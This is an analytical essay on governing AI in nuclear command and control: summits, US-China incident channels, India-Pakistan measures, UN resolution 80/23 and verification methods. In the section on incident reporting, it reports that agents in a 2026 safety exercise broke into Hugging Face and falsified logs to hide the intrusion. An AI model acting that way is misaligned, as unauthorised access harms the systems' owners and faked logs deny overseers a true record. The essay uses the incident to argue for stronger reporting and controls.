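On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints their four-point joint declaration in full. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

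The declaration also sets no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The line about nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan, who said it in 1984 and adopted it jointly with Mikhail Gorbachev a year later. The leaders of the P5 repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats.

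Days before the summit, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had suggested more useful text on AI. TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures* quotes him proposing a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, along with technical talks on operating practices. At the summit, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. These could also have more effect than the summit declaration. As first steps, the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China open its own risk reduction centre and that the three powers notify each other of missile launches. Russia already has launch notification agreements with the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. China gave voluntary notice of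 two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, so it evidently sees some value in the practice.

In the larger forum, the P5 process, officials from Britain, France, China, Russia and the United States have met since 2009 under a rotating chair. The process is tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has produced a glossary of nuclear terms and a series of talks on nuclear doctrine. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* describes these talks as largely static. Each state gives a formal presentation, which does little to show how a rival might misread that state's posture. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China have resisted new measures to reduce risk, though both have recently been willing to discuss specific tools.

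The P5 have not published a joint text on AI. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that they were consulting again in late 2026. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the association, describes closed consultations on strategic stability and the risks of AI. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and even if its account is right, closed talks give outsiders no commitment to check.

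Unofficial experts have been more active. The Normandy P5 Initiative, which brings together non-government specialists from the five countries, discussed AI in nuclear command in Geneva in December 2023 and again online in June 2024. All five governments fund a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute set up in the summer of 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

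### Parallel statements and shared definitions

The easiest next step would be for several governments to make the same promise at the same time, each in its own words. They would look responsible without giving up any capability, and their officials could cite the promise against a risky project. Most nuclear-armed states have already made some national pledge of human control, so the difficulty is the wording. Russia, for example, opposes putting "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "reliability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define these terms clearly.

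A government could also use such a statement to deflect questions about the software that informs its leaders. That would be harder if each statement specified where in the chain from warning to launch the promise begins. States could also announce fail-safe reviews, which need no negotiation, treaty or verification, as the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) points out.

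Agreeing on definitions is harder. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang wants the United States and China to share a definition of meaningful human control, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Sisson and Jiang take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

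The P5 glossary shows that rivals can agree on words, although it took them several years and did not bring their policies closer. A precise definition of human control would be more sensitive than most of the glossary's entries, because it could reveal how a command system works or show that an existing system fails to qualify. Negotiators would be tempted to write a definition that fits whatever their own side already has. They could also talk for years while their governments pointed to the talks as progress, which is a danger of confidence-building generally, according to War on the Rocks. Defining "AI incident" first would be more practical, because the new US-China channel cannot work until both sides know what the term covers.

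### Telling a rival about an incident

Each side has good reason to report an AI incident, because a rival that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate. The people interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on what should trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

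Triolo's threshold would catch problems earlier but could produce far more reports. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If they had ended up in a Chinese network, Triolo's rule would have required a report, while Chan's might not have. Triolo's lower threshold is better for nuclear command because an intruder can do nothing visible for months and still be able to blind a warning system.

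The US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, because neither can share what it does not know. Someone in each government must then decide whether to pass a report to the other. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear arms control, but in Washington responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that an endorsement by the leaders without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel rather than a process".

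A hotline also needs someone to answer it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that had drifted across the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI, but it would face the same delays. The two sides could agree that the duty officer only has to confirm receipt and pass the message up, not reply to its content. The officer could then accept a warning immediately without appearing to make policy.

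The false report about the cargo of a Chinese ship, which nearly led American forces to board it, shows how awkward a real notification would be. Suppose Chinese radar had tracked the approaching aircraft. Washington would have wanted Beijing to know that they were turning back, but it would not have wanted to explain that a language model had misread secret intercepts. A good rule would therefore require a state to say what its forces are doing without explaining the error behind it. Washington would have needed to say only that its aircraft were leaving and that it planned no further action.

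A state could abuse the channel by attacking on purpose and then calling the attack an accident to delay the response, so receiving a notification should not oblige a state to relax its defences. A caller who supplies the technical details needed to shut out a runaway agent is more believable than one who only apologises. If the victim reports an intrusion, it reveals to a possible attacker that it has detected the intrusion, and perhaps how.

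### No cyberattacks on nuclear command by AI

Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would set explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

Both governments would gain from such a rule. An agent that exceeded its instructions inside a warning network could start a nuclear crisis that its owners never wanted, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents do exceed their instructions. The rule also restricts governments less than it seems to, because a person could still order the same attack under the wording of both proposals. A state could even adopt the rule alone, because it would benefit from restraining its own agents whatever its rival did.

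A state under cyberattack cannot tell whether a person or a program started the attack. It may not even be able to tell the attack from spying, since an intruder needs much the same access for both. Nuclear and conventional forces also share satellites and networks, so an AI agent sent to jam ordinary military traffic could hit nuclear communications by accident. No military will give a rival a list of the systems that are off limits, though that would be the obvious way to prevent such accidents.

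A government could launch a deliberate attack and blame a malfunctioning agent. It could also technically comply with the rule by having an officer approve a whole campaign in advance and letting the software choose the targets weeks later. To prevent both, the rule would have to make a state responsible for everything its agents do and require a named person to approve each network they enter. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command, whoever starts them, would protect both sides much better. But intelligence agencies would have to give up access they value, which is probably why these proposals don't include such a ban.

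### Sharing test practice and exercising together

States benefit when their rivals' software works well, because a false alarm in Beijing or Moscow could kill people in Washington. American officials reasoned similarly in the early 1960s when they publicly described the electronic locks on American weapons, hoping the Soviet Union would install its own. Bessent expects a more modest exchange about testing advanced models before their release, which would cover commercial products but not necessarily military ones.

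Both the United States and China are suspicious of even limited cooperation. Trump does not want to share the American lead in technology, and China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Cooperation on military software also faces a legal obstacle. Since 1999, an American law has barred the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by inappropriately exposing certain subjects, including nuclear operations. Civilian laboratories or safety institutes would therefore have to begin the cooperation.

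A state could abuse the exchange by presenting only the methods that make its own systems look good while looking for gaps in its rival's. As with published standards, the safest course would be to share general methods and keep the results secret.

Joint exercises would teach both sides more than any document. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Officers from two countries could develop some by playing out a crisis between fictional states. The first exercise should be simpler. One side would send a message about an imaginary incident, and both would measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act. If it took two days, the governments would know that their channel was too slow to help with a missile that arrives in thirty minutes.

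The measurement also makes exercises dangerous, because a government that knows how long its rival takes to decide, and who has to agree, could time a real attack accordingly. Governments also cancel military contacts to show displeasure, and tend to do so when tension is high and practice would be most valuable. American and Chinese naval officers already meet to discuss encounters at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their most recent meeting was in Shanghai during the week of the summit. Those meetings would be a natural place to start such exercises, perhaps with the behaviour of uncrewed vessels, because the officers know each other's procedures and deal with real incidents.

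### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have more formal arrangements with each other than the United States has with China, though they have fought more recently.

| Arrangement | United States and Russia | United States and China | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line | Leaders, since 1963 | Leaders, since 1998; defence ministries, since 2008, with interruptions | Military operations chiefs, since 1971 |
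| Notice of missile tests | Yes | No agreement | Ballistic missiles only, since 2005 |
| Notice of nuclear accidents | Since 1971 | No agreement | Since 2007 |
| Risk reduction centres | Since 1987 | None | None |
| Joint statement on human control of nuclear use | None | Since 2024 | None |

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, through several crises.

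In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but the accident showed gaps in the two countries' arrangements. Their agreement on missile tests did not apply, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. India did not use the hotline to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident two days later. Pakistani officers had to work out what the missile was without India's help, and an AI program would have had some reason to classify it as an attack.

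India and Pakistan both support human control over nuclear decisions, so a joint statement would need little new language, but signing one could be difficult so soon after the fighting of May 2025. Extending their existing agreements would do more good. The two could add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement on notifying each other of ballistic missile tests, and require an immediate call about any unintended launch, with or without a warhead. They could also extend the 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities to cover cyberattacks and command centres. The command centres would have to be left off the lists of facilities that the two countries exchange, since neither side would reveal where they are.

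Deepfakes make a trusted line more important in South Asia, where a missile could arrive within minutes. In November 2008, days after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister got through to Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. That caller had to imitate the voice himself, but software can now do it for anyone. An encrypted text link like the one set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963 would be much harder to fake than a telephone call. India and Pakistan used the hotline between their military operations chiefs to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025, but only after four days of fighting.

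India would be cautious about cooperating further with Pakistan alone, because its nuclear forces are also meant to deter China. Anything India told Pakistan, a close partner of China, about its warning software could reach the Chinese military. An agreement to share testing practices would therefore probably have to include China, while a promise to report an accidental launch would not.

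## What can states without nuclear weapons do?

If a false warning started a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, smoke from burning cities could cut harvests around the world, including in the 184 UN member states that have no nuclear weapons. Some of those states also take part in nuclear command. Canadian officers at NORAD help judge whether a signal is an attack, and one of the radars they rely on is in Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark.

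These governments can ask questions as allies or hosts, withhold equipment, pay for research, and vote, but none of them can make a nuclear-armed state change its software.

### Bases, alliances and trade

Canada has the strongest position. A Canadian officer who assesses an alarm at NORAD depends on the same merged data as an American colleague. The Canadian government therefore has good reason to ask how NORAD tested a program such as Pathfinder, and it could tell its officers not to rely on a program that failed its tests.

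Countries that only host equipment have less influence. In 2004 the United States agreed to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its military facilities in Greenland. Pine Gap, a joint base in central Australia, relays data from American warning satellites. But an AI program that interprets the data could run in Colorado without changes at either site. The hosts would have to ask for a say in how the United States uses the data, which is a much larger request.

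Threatening to close its site would be a poor way for a host to make nuclear warning safer. Without the radar in Greenland, officers would have one fewer independent source to check a satellite report against. Such confrontations can also weaken a state's alliances. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the following year.

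Private consultation is easier. More than thirty countries are under a "nuclear umbrella", a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Every NATO member except France sits in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, and Japan and South Korea hold their own talks with the United States. An ally could use these meetings to ask how long an American president would have to reject a machine's assessment, or which office can refuse to approve a program. Several NATO countries' air forces also train to drop American nuclear bombs, so their governments could set rules for the software used to plan those missions.

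Export controls are less precise. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands already restricts exports of these machines to China. Such controls can slow a country's whole AI industry, but they cannot target only its nuclear command, because hospitals and command centres can use the same chips. A program that filters missile alarms may also need only a few older chips. A supplier could more easily trace specialised parts such as infrared detectors, but withholding them might make a rival's warning satellites less reliable.

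States without nuclear weapons can fund research without permission from a nuclear-armed state. Sweden helps to fund the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which published Saalman's survey of Chinese, Indian and American systems and one of the five governance proposals. Other governments could fund work on shared definitions and test methods, which any nuclear command could then use in secret.

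### What resolution 80/23 asks for

In July 2025, Mexico began consultations on a draft UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined Mexico as main sponsors, and ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, signed on later. Mexico's foreign ministry, quoted in SinEmbargo's *La ONU respalda iniciativa de México* (2025), called the result the first General Assembly resolution on the subject.

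The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens with nine paragraphs of background. The first three reaffirm that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, recall a UN appeal for ways to prevent nuclear war, and call for urgent steps to reduce risk, which are "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The fourth notes that states are bringing AI into many kinds of military systems.

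The main concern, in the fifth paragraph, is that AI could weaken human control, distort the information used to make a decision and shorten the time to respond. The sixth paragraph lists technical causes, including malfunctions, intrusions and "hallucinations", the false outputs that some AI programs produce. It loosely describes automation bias, a human tendency, as something that affects training data.

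The seventh and eighth paragraphs take note of existing promises by China and the United States, and by France and Britain, to maintain human control. None of these four governments later voted for the resolution. The ninth says that AI might also help verify disarmament and that states should explore this.

The four operative paragraphs that follow contain the Assembly's requests and decisions. In the first, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, although it cannot bind its members on such matters. The demand covers entire systems, including warning and communications equipment, so it goes well beyond the American and Chinese affirmation of 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution does not define control or oversight.

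The second operative paragraph would be the most useful in practice. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. "Operationalizing" human control would mean turning the principle into procedures. The paragraph also asks nuclear-weapon states to inform other states about these measures, but voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could comply without revealing anything. Diplomats often use "nuclear-weapon States" only for the P5. On that reading, the request leaves out the other four nuclear-armed states.

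The third stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would work out in existing disarmament forums. Mexico pointed out that the resolution creates no new process and costs nothing, which made it easier to support but left nobody in charge of the work. The fourth puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026, so states can debate it again but may not agree on a stronger text.

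### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

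In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for the United States and Britain, complained that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits and repeated the three states' 2022 promise of human control. Russia had objected the day before (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). It considered the draft premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and it wanted the states with nuclear weapons to lead the discussion.

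India gave its reasons on 3 November. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that AI in NC3 raises questions and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, two points India repeated in October 2026. He added that AI could also improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
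| United States, France, Britain | Against | Too little about the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature without agreed definitions; mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Against | None in its statements on other nuclear resolutions |
| North Korea | Against | None in its statement on other nuclear resolutions |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS |
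| India | Abstained | Concepts unclear; AI could also help |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out risks beyond NC3 and differences between states' practices, according to RSIS |

Before the full Assembly voted, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted separately on two paragraphs. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records each country's vote. Pakistan, which supported the paragraph on AI's technical flaws, was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for any of the contested text. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and Israel voted against even the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda.

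A lack of balance does not easily explain that vote, since the agenda paragraph mentions neither benefits nor risks. Another possible reason is that the United States wants the committee to stop voting on the same nuclear subjects every year. Russia's position is also awkward, because it objected that states have no common understanding of the key terms and then opposed a resolution that calls on them to develop one.

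### Allies and prohibition states

Most states under a nuclear umbrella abstained in the committee, including Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons. These 31 countries accounted for most of the 44 abstentions. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. South Korea also voted against the paragraph on technical flaws.

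Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted for the resolution. Its delegate called it an important signal that states expect human control and openness about nuclear policies. Australia shared Japan's reason for abstaining, that the text should have said more about opportunities, but supported it anyway. Its vote shows that an ally can support such a resolution without giving up that protection. Japan, Canada and Belgium took a smaller step by voting to keep the subject on the agenda.

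Many of the resolution's supporters want to prohibit nuclear weapons altogether. All six main sponsors have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But the treaty has only 75 parties, so many of the 118 states that voted for the resolution, such as Switzerland and Singapore, have not joined it.

Some states that supported the text still had complaints. Switzerland thought the paragraph on technical flaws confused ordinary digital faults with those specific to AI, and might wrongly imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. It also wanted more detail about what human control requires for nuclear weapons and how the work should continue. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to try to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which had "elected to turn their back" anyway.

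These complaints show how hard it would be to write a resolution that more states would accept. A paragraph on benefits might persuade Japan and perhaps India, but it could lose support among states that already find the text too weak. Definitions would be a better addition, because Russia, India and Switzerland all asked for more clarity. The sponsors could also replace the general request for published policies with specific questions about who approves and reviews AI for nuclear use. Answering these would not reveal how any weapon works, and governments would find it harder to respond with another statement of principle.

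### Treaty conferences

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. These conferences let non-nuclear states question the P5 directly, since all five belong to the treaty and have promised to pursue disarmament under it. But participants try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single objection can block the whole text. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed to reach agreement. The 2026 conference also ended without agreement in May, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI.

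States that want a commitment on AI can reuse wording that came close to agreement at a failed conference. In the First Committee in 2025, for example, Austria complained that a Japanese resolution had ignored the progress negotiators made on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons at a 2022 conference, even though that conference never adopted its document. States should be careful about presenting such wording as agreed, because a government that accepted a sentence as part of a larger bargain may reject it when it is proposed separately.

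The parties to the prohibition treaty reached agreement at their first review conference, in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. They warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase the risks from nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Twenty-six countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty joined the 75 parties, as did 46 observers.

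The parties to the prohibition treaty agree more easily because the states whose behaviour they want to change are absent. Their statement adds little to resolution 80/23 beyond an explicit mention of early warning. The observers may be the most useful audience, since they can hear the case for human control without having to accept a ban on nuclear weapons.

### Summits on military AI

Another set of meetings deals with military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in The Hague in February 2023, where participants endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear weapons, in almost the same words as the American, British and French promise of 2022. The United States endorsed the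 document, but China did not.

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, so it evidently had no objection to the principle of human control in the summit document's sentence on nuclear weapons. That sentence repeated a promise that the three Western nuclear powers had already made. But resolution 80/23 later asked them to publish how they would keep it. The three powers opposed the resolution, and their allies abstained.

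The process then lost support. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, including Britain and France but not the United States or China. An expert commission attached to the summits had published its guidance in 2025, but it cannot replace the two governments furthest ahead in AI.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI at the first summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France but not Russia or China. The first version included a sentence on nuclear weapons that has since been removed, so a country can endorse the declaration without promising anything about nuclear command.

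American policy has since turned against wider rules of this kind. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States supported a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next version in 2025, when the First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. The 2025 version asked only for efforts to address opportunities and risks, and for a three-day meeting, but American diplomats warned that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States is therefore unlikely to press other states to strengthen the political declaration it wrote.

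Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have met similar opposition, and in November 2026 they produced an agreement that leaves open whether future rules will be binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

### Do resolutions matter if no nuclear-armed state supports them?

A sceptic could say that 118 governments backed resolution 80/23, which calls on the nine nuclear-armed states to act, and that those nine have declined. There is no public sign that any of them has changed its nuclear software because of the resolution. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

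RSIS is more hopeful. It argues that the resolution gives later negotiations a reference point, and that the opposition of four of the P5 suggests they were guarding against new expectations. This second claim may be right, but governments also vote against resolutions they consider badly written. The votes against the agenda paragraph are better evidence for it, because a country that expected the debate to have no effect would have little reason to prevent it.

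The resolution had one visible effect, which was to make several governments explain their positions in public. The United States repeated the wording on human control that it had adopted under a previous president. India described its position, and Russia gave reasons that other states can now answer. These statements are useful because an ally or a legislator can quote them when a government proposes something that contradicts them. However, other things were scarcer in this field than statements about human control.

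Ireland had no nuclear weapons and little power, but it helped put non-proliferation on the international agenda before the large powers were ready. In 1958 it proposed a UN resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons, then withdrew it for lack of support. The United States abstained on a later version in 1960 but joined a unanimous vote in favour the following year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

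But the United States and the Soviet Union eventually wanted that treaty, because it would stop other countries from getting the bomb. Non-nuclear states should therefore look for rules on AI that nuclear-armed states might also come to want. A promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war is already such a rule, but an obligation to report how warning software works is not, at least while governments think the information would help an enemy.

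Campaigners against nuclear weapons claim that the prohibition treaty has had a quicker effect. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the December conference had influenced countries that boycotted it. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for test victims. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and victims had been demanding these steps for years, so the conference may have had little influence. Compensating victims is also a much smaller concession for a government than accepting a restriction on its nuclear command.

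### Does making the weapons safer make them acceptable?

Some supporters of disarmament worry more that states will agree on how to use AI responsibly in nuclear command than that they will fail to agree. By agreeing, states may seem to accept that there is a responsible way to threaten a nuclear war. In 2025, New Zealand raised a similar objection to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in Japan's resolution, because it suggests that some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. Equatorial Guinea, one of the sponsors of resolution 80/23, told the committee that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable.

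The sponsors tried to prevent this reading. Every operative paragraph except the one about the agenda applies only until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe stressed that its vote in favour was not a licence to use or threaten to use them, and Iran said that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. Such qualifications protect a government's legal position but may have less effect on public opinion. A headline that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons sounds reassuring, and few readers will look for the clause about elimination.

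Discussion of AI can also make people less comfortable with nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, written by disarmament campaigners, uses the risks of AI to argue that deterrence was already precarious. It warns that adding AI's hallucinations, speed and unexplained decisions to that system would be catastrophic, and presents Mexico's resolution as an attempt to prevent this. An official who tries to work out how a leader could check a warning of attack in two minutes may well conclude that deterrence is part of the problem, as well as the software.

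The objection is more convincing against some measures than others. If a government certifies its warning software as safe and then cites the certificate to justify launching on warning, it has used a safety measure to preserve a dangerous policy. A promise not to launch until it has confirmed nuclear explosions would instead make it rely less on both the software and the threat of a quick launch. Disarmament advocates can support that promise without endorsing the weapons, and the promise would protect people during the years or decades that elimination might take.

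States without nuclear weapons can also watch how nuclear-armed states use their promises on AI. Critics fear that a government could list human control among its disarmament achievements while enlarging its arsenal. If one did, non-nuclear states could ask it to report separately on how it prevents accidental use and how many weapons it has given up.

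## How could compliance be verified without exposing secrets?

When a nuclear-armed government reports how it prevents accidental use, other states have to take its word. Compliance with arms control treaties has usually been easier to verify, because states can use satellites to count missile silos and monitor submarine construction, and inspectors can then check the numbers on the ground. Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this approach fails for AI in nuclear command. Satellites cannot show what programmers do indoors, an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without reading its code, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreed limit on such AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

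A government can also copy a program in seconds, hide the copy, and reinstall a forbidden version as soon as the inspectors leave. And inspection is dangerous for the state that allows it. A rival with a copy of an alarm filter could test simulated missile plumes on it until the filter classified one as sunlight. A rival that learned how launch orders travel would know where to block them.

### How inspectors can confirm a warhead without seeing its design

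*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) explains that nuclear verification has taken two main forms. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under arms control treaties, rivals check each other, sometimes from a distance and sometimes up close. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

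These inspectors were looking for missiles, but a treaty that limited stored warheads would need a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing how its owner built it.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation, and a computer in a sealed box compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The box then shows only a green or a red light. The owner may fear that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. To reassure each other, the two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

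A zero-knowledge method avoids recording the secret. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed one for warheads in 2014. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when inspectors fire neutrons through a genuine warhead, 600 should reach one point on a detector and 900 should reach another. The real numbers are secret because they reveal how much material the neutrons met. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner loads the detector beforehand with 400 counts at the first point and 100 at the second. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000 at both points, so the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake lets 750 neutrons through at the first point, the total there is 1,150 and a spot appears. Chance typically shifts a count of 1,000 by about 32, its square root, so an excess of 150 is unlikely to be chance alone. Inspectors would need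 longer measurements to detect a fake that more closely resembled a genuine warhead.

The owner could still cheat by loading the detector to match the fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead known to be real. An owner who cheats has an even chance of escaping detection each time, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping it ten times in a row.

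The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a team that in 2016 tested a method in which "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes a neutron imaging system, built since then, that correctly accepted a matching object and rejected a different one. Its developers are working towards the approval that nuclear facilities would require. No treaty uses such a method yet.

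### Why software is harder

All these methods depend on physics. Plutonium emits radiation that its owner cannot switch off, and a fake that matches a warhead at every point is very hard to build. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

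Quantity is also a poor guide to how dangerous software is. The International Atomic Energy Agency can define how much plutonium is enough for a bomb, but in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda writes that it is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous. The danger also depends on where a program is used, since one that is harmless in a classroom may be dangerous in a warning centre.

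To verify many promises about nuclear command, inspectors would have to confirm that something is absent, whereas warhead inspectors have to confirm that something is present. Confirming that a command centre contains no forbidden program would require examining every computer in it.

Lin is therefore right about a general ban, but a government could try to prove something narrower. It could show that it has a policy on AI, that it tested a particular system, that it installed the version it tested, or that no AI program can trigger a launch.

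| Claim | Possible evidence | What it leaves open | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Published doctrine, laws and orders | Whether anyone follows the policy | Routine |
| A system was tested | Observed drills, outside test reports | Whether the test was realistic | Common in civil industry; no public example in nuclear command |
| A given version is installed | Cryptographic commitment, hardware that attests to what it runs | What other computers run, and whether the program is safe | Both in commercial use, but attestation is weak against a computer's owner |
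| No AI path leads to launch | Separate networks, one-way links, manual authentication | Hidden connections, and people who act on AI advice | Parts in wide use; no known inspections between rivals |

### Showing that a policy exists and that a system was tested

A government can prove that it has a policy by publishing it. Outsiders can then compare the text with budgets, contracts, laws and officials' testimony, which are harder to fake. For example, if the policy gives one office the power to approve AI for nuclear use, that office should have staff and money. This comparison works much better for the United States than for China or North Korea, so the United States would give its rivals more evidence than it received. Su and colleagues suggest that each nuclear-armed state declare its strategy for AI in its nuclear forces, and that the UN Security Council might endorse a joint declaration.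 An endorsement would give the declarations more political weight but would not show that states were following them.

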